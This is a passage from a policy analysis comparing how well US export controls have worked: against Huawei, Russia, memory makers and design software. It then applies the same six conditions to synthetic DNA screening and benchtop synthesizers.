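The 2020 rule against Huawei had the quickest effect. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated at the time that TSMC made more than 98 per cent of the chips for Huawei's phones. BIS announced the first version of the rule in May, and TSMC stopped deliveries in mid-September. By then it had supplied 8.8 million of the 15 million 5-nanometre chips Huawei had ordered, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, its second-largest customer, because it could not run its factories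 without American tools.

Ryan and Burman (2024) report in *The United States–China 'tech war'* that Huawei's share of the world smartphone market fell from 18.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2020 to 8.9 per cent in the fourth, and was 3.6 per cent in November 2023. The phones Huawei launched in August 2021 had only 4G.

These figures overstate what the FDPR did. Huawei sold its cheaper Honor brand in November 2020, which removed many phones from its total. Huawei had also lost Google's apps under the ordinary Entity List restrictions of 2019, which, unlike the cutoff of 5G chips, did not depend on controlling foreign factories. Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven, in *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?*, attribute the damage in Europe and the United States to both losses.

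The toolmakers' association SEMI and the law firm Skadden (2020) both warned that the rule could turn foreign chipmakers away from American tools. No large chipmaker outside China is known to have replaced its American tools since then, probably because no other supplier could equip a whole factory.

### Two million dies through other customers

The rule worked less well once Huawei stopped ordering under its own name. In 2024 the teardown firm TechInsights found a die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose TSMC-made chip matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*.

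Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Other analysts put the number at nearly 3 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025). The later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so Huawei had enough for 1 million to 1.5 million processors, or three to five years' production at the 300,000 a year that one analysis projected for 2026.

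TSMC had good reason to avoid this. Dylan Patel estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, according to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If that is right, the maximum fine would be twice that, about $1 billion. Reuters reported the same figure in April 2025 as a possible settlement. But TSMC sees only the company that places the order, and it has since said that it cannot guarantee where its chips end up (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*).

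A false customer is a smaller problem for ASML, whose engineers install each scanner and can see what factory they are in.

The diversion did not restore Huawei's access to TSMC. The dies came from a 7-nanometre process, while TSMC was already making 3-nanometre chips for other customers, and the supply ended when TSMC discovered the match. Even so, Huawei obtained enough dies to supply its AI business for years, despite a rule that stopped nearly all of its known orders.

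### Ordinary chips for Russia

The Russian case had more allied support but a worse result. BIS introduced two FDPRs for Russia in February 2022 and extended them to Belarus in early March. From the start, it exempted more than thirty partner countries that had adopted or promised similar controls. South Korea was not among them at first, but its government announced its own restrictions within days, and Washington agreed to exempt it in early March. The prospect of an exemption seems to have pushed a reluctant South Korea to act sooner, though it also faced strong diplomatic pressure to join.

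The partners in the sanctions on Russia included nearly every country that makes advanced chips. Direct sales to Russia collapsed, but Russian weapons mostly need ordinary chips, which manufacturers produce by the billion and distributors resell worldwide. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies, in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. Traders in Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia soon supplied the components that manufacturers had stopped selling to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent below their level before the sanctions.

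The controls did make the goods more expensive for Russia. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese prices for controlled goods going to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same goods going elsewhere. The added cost is still much less than the controls were meant to impose.

A short calculation shows why the number of sellers matters so much. If each of n sellers independently refuses a forbidden order with probability r, the chance that all of them refuse is

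rⁿ

If there are three sellers and each refuses 95 per cent of the time, the buyer fails 86 per cent of the time. With 200 such sellers, the buyer almost always finds one that will deliver. Even if each seller refuses 99 per cent of the time, all 200 refuse in only 13 per cent of cases. The calculation assumes that the buyer can keep asking without being punished, which was largely true of Russian purchasing agents.

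### Memory from South Korea

High-bandwidth memory is closer to the Huawei case. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and all three use American tools. When BIS extended the advanced-computing FDPR to this memory in December 2024, it restricted Micron as well as the two Korean companies. South Korea could do little to resist because it relies on American troops and because Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring new tools into their Chinese factories.

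Samsung and SK Hynix both said they had stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions (MEXC). But Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found older memory from both companies in samples of the Ascend 910C. The memory could have been sold before the rule. Reports of the coming ban had appeared by the summer of 2024, and Chinese companies bought large quantities of Samsung's memory before it took effect. This memory is easy to stockpile because a stack is the size of a fingernail and needs no maintenance.

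The rule also had a loophole, since it applied to separate stacks but generally not to stacks already packaged with a processor. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that intermediaries had attached Samsung stacks to cheap chips with weak solder so that the buyer in China could remove the stacks.

These losses delayed the rule's effect by perhaps a year. Huawei now depends on its remaining stock and on Chinese producers that cannot yet make enough. So the FDPR can work well on a small item that needs no servicing, if only a few companies make it and the buyer cannot stockpile enough to last until a domestic supplier catches up.

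### Design software, restricted for five weeks

Three companies supply most of the software used to design modern chips: Synopsys and Cadence, both from California, and the German company Siemens, which entered the business by buying Mentor Graphics of Oregon in 2017. In late May 2025 BIS sent them letters requiring licences for sales to China. All three stopped or restricted access within days. Siemens complied without the US asking Germany to change its law, because the software was largely American.

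The restriction ended in early July, before it could have much effect on Chinese chip design, and Synopsys and Cadence could sell to China again. While it lasted, customers could still use the software they had installed, though they would eventually have needed updates and new licence keys. *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay by Farrell and Newman, reports that American officials acknowledged making concessions on chip controls to get China to ease its restrictions on rare earths. Farrell and Newman argue that Washington must now defend itself against other countries' chokepoints as well as use its own.

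The software met most of the six conditions, and the suppliers obeyed immediately. Washington dropped the control because it could not tolerate China's retaliation. The six conditions don't cover retaliation because they all concern the supplier and its home government. A compelled control also requires that the target be unable to hurt the United States more than the control is worth.

Software is also hard to trace. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university, which had obtained the company's tools under another name. Some of those sales dated from 2015.

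### Synthetic DNA and American law

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that researchers send them and deliver it by post, usually for ordinary medical or agricultural work. The same service could help someone build a dangerous virus, and advances in AI could enable more people to try. Many companies therefore compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

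*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and none looked as promising. But screening by DNA suppliers has mostly been voluntary, and researchers who tested suppliers found that many screened badly or not at all.

No American law yet requires all DNA suppliers to screen their orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science research money to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the terms. A certified supplier must check customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National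 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, confirms that the April 2024 framework made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, is therefore not quite right to describe the earlier American system as voluntary self-regulation. The framework's weakness was that suppliers vouched for themselves. The new policy has NIST test them, although Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money.

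The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or their suppliers, and a later administration could withdraw it. Other American laws require a licence to export genetic material from certain pathogens, and laboratories must register before they hold the complete infectious genomes of some viruses. Neither rule makes suppliers screen customers' orders.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules within a year. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January, the date given in AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither is law,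 and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is already asking for a combined bill in the next Congress.

The United States would therefore find it awkward to compel foreign suppliers now, because it does not require the same of all its own suppliers. Farrell and Newman found the same kind of gap with the internet.

### Two hundred suppliers, a third of them in China

About 200 companies sell DNA long enough to make up whole genes, according to IFP. A quarter of them are in the United States, 33 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the EU. Up to five times as many companies sell shorter pieces. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, puts the US share of sales at 55 per cent, but also calls the market competitive and fragmented. The number of companies matters more for security than their sales, because a small supplier can fill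 a dangerous order just as a large one can.

The US government has less leverage over synthesis companies than over ASML, because they don't depend on any American input the way ASML depends on Cymer's light sources. They use equipment and chemicals from several countries, and Chinese synthesis companies don't need American engineers to keep running. The product is a small tube sent by post that needs no servicing and would be very hard to trace after delivery, so any check has to happen before the supplier ships it.

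IFP thinks that screening DNA orders could still work if more than 80 per cent of companies did it. It modelled a buyer who tries to get dangerous DNA and may give up, get caught or try again. In the model, coverage of 10 or 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but the benefits rise quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. If every company outside China screened its orders, coverage would be 67 per cent. That would help a good deal, but reaching the 80 per cent target would require some Chinese companies to screen too, as a few of the largest already do voluntarily.

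Unlike chip controls, DNA screening aims to deter buyers from trying. SMIC loses nothing by asking ten companies for an etcher, but the police may investigate a criminal who asks a careful DNA supplier for part of a dangerous virus. IFP therefore argues that screening can still work if one supplier is careless. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had a transmitter, because thieves could not tell which cars had one.

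The comparison goes too far. Car thieves steal many cars and are likely to steal one with a transmitter sooner or later, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once. In IFP's own model, the coverage that was enough for LoJack brings almost no benefit. The uncertainty also depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen, so IFP advises against publishing lists. But the November policy needs something close to a list, because thousands of grant-funded researchers must know where they may buy.

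Technical change could also weaken screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an article from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They want to extend screening to shorter pieces, which would bring in many more suppliers and make foreign suppliers harder to cover.

### Benchtop machines and reagents

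Benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it, resemble chipmaking tools in some respects. *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Rossa 2026), a short paper written with the research group Apart Research, counts nine vendors and eleven families of machine. The United States already requires export licences for some of the machines, in line with the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The machines also contain chips, so BIS could claim jurisdiction over foreign-made synthesizers as it does over ASML's scanners.

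An export licence decides who may receive a machine, but it does not by itself control what DNA the owner prints. The November policy deals with this by requiring new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not approved. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* says that cryptography can allow such checks even on machines without an internet connection, and recommends a security certificate for each model. Foreign manufacturers that want to sell to American universities will have to build in this restriction, and may well find it simplest to include it in every machine.

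Older machines are the policy's weak point. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy does not cover machines already in use. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them (王).

The chemicals might offer a second means of control. Rossa finds that every easy-to-use machine that can make longer DNA relies on proprietary reagents. If so, the manufacturer could check a customer again each time it sold a refill, much as ASML could withhold a spare part. Export controls do not currently cover these reagents. The finding comes from a quick survey of a young market and would matter less if other companies learned to make compatible refills. Ordinary reagents for older machines have many legitimate uses and sellers, so restricting them would be much like restricting ordinary chips.

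Benchtop machines are the best candidate for a method like the one used for chip tools, and the time to act is while there are few manufacturers and machines. IFP and Monrad and colleagues both say that nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

### The cases compared

The table applies the six conditions to each case. "Lasting need" means that the buyer still depends on the supplier after delivery.

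| Case | Few sellers | Vital US input | Home states depend on US | Traceable | Lasting need | US binds its own firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Machines yes, parts less so | Yes | Yes | Allies restricted many sales but not servicing |
| Chips for Huawei, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | TSMC stopped in four months; over 2 million dies diverted later |
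| Chips for Russia, 2022 | No | Yes | Makers yes, many resellers no | No | No | Yes | Higher prices, but supplies continued |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Open sales stopped after Chinese stockpiling |
| Design software, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Suppliers obeyed; US lifted the control in about five weeks |
| Gene-length DNA | No | No | Partly | No | No | Only through federal funding | Not tried |
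| Benchtop synthesizers | Yes, for now | Uncertain | Mostly | Partly | Probably, through refills | Partly | Not tried |
| Ordinary DNA reagents | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Not tried |

The method's success seems to depend mostly on there being few sellers. The rules against Huawei and Russia rested on nearly the same legal claim. In both cases the chips were made with American tools, American companies faced the same restrictions, and the chips were equally hard to trace. Huawei lost its supply because only TSMC and Samsung could make the chips it needed. Russia could buy common chips from any trader who had them, so a count of sellers has to include resellers as well as manufacturers.

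Restrictions on servicing look less important than the chip-tool case alone suggests, because the controls on Huawei's chips and on high-bandwidth memory had large effects without them. They matter most when the target already owns the goods.

A market with few sellers creates a chokepoint, but whoever controls an input those sellers need decides how to use the chokepoint. The United States controls such an input for chipmaking tools. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and the concentration of that market gives Washington no power.

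The comparison has limits. Washington restricted its own companies in all five cases with a result, so they provide no evidence of what would happen without such restrictions. Washington also chose these targets partly because it expected to succeed. The two clearest successes both involved advanced chips, which depend on the same American tools.

### Access to the American market

Compulsion could still work for goods that fail some of these tests, because the United States has other ways to put pressure on a supplier, such as making compliance a condition of selling to Americans. This can work even if the supplier uses no American technology, as long as it wants American customers.

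The Senate's DNA bill covers anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to people in the United States, wherever the seller is, and it does not limit the duty to screen orders to American ones. A company that broke the rules could face a court order and damages of up to $750,000. The US government might struggle to collect the money abroad, but recipients of federal funds could no longer buy from the company.

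Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that such requirements could spread screening around the world without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German company that had already adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. One company is limited evidence, but it made the change without anyone threatening the German government.

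Screening is also cheap, which makes the DNA case easier than the chip-tool case in one important way. Suppose a foreign company makes a share u of its sales in the United States, earns a profit margin m on them, and would have to spend a share c of its total sales on screening every order. It gains by complying if

u × m > c

IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI and $14.04 with a human reviewer. For a new customer who places one $140 order, that is 0.8 per cent of the price with AI and 10 per cent with a human reviewer. At a 20 per cent margin, a company that uses AI should comply if it makes more than about 4 per cent of its sales in the United States. With human reviewers, the threshold rises to half. Better software could persuade more foreign companies to comply than harsher penalties would. ASML, by comparison, would have to give up about a fifth of its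 sales.

The rule would help the rest of the world only if it covered all of a company's orders. If it covered only American orders, the company could screen those and leave its other customers unchecked.

Financial sanctions can reach companies that have no American customers. A trader in Hong Kong may not care about BIS, but its bank needs dollars. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, and Chinese exports to Russia fell in March from a year earlier. The effect faded as traders found smaller banks and other ways to pay, and Chinese exports to Russia rose slightly over the year.

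Financial institutions sometimes comply with US sanctions without their own governments' agreement. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks in November 2018 after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, although the EU opposed them. The threat of US sanctions might similarly deter small dealers from selling scanner parts to restricted Chinese factories.

Using banks to enforce DNA screening would be crude. A bank cannot tell from a $140 payment whether the supplier checked the sequence, so it might refuse to serve the whole industry, including the companies that screen properly.

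Market access is the better tool for DNA, but it has the least effect on companies that sell only at home, and China has more suppliers than any other country. Covering those companies would require a Chinese rule. Beijing has its own reasons to want one, since an epidemic would not stop at its border. The British government has similar reasons to require screening, and a British cost-benefit study that IFP cites estimated that mandatory screening would save £3.50 for every £1 it cost. The EU, Britain and New Zealand are already working on requirements, although the United States has not set them a deadline.
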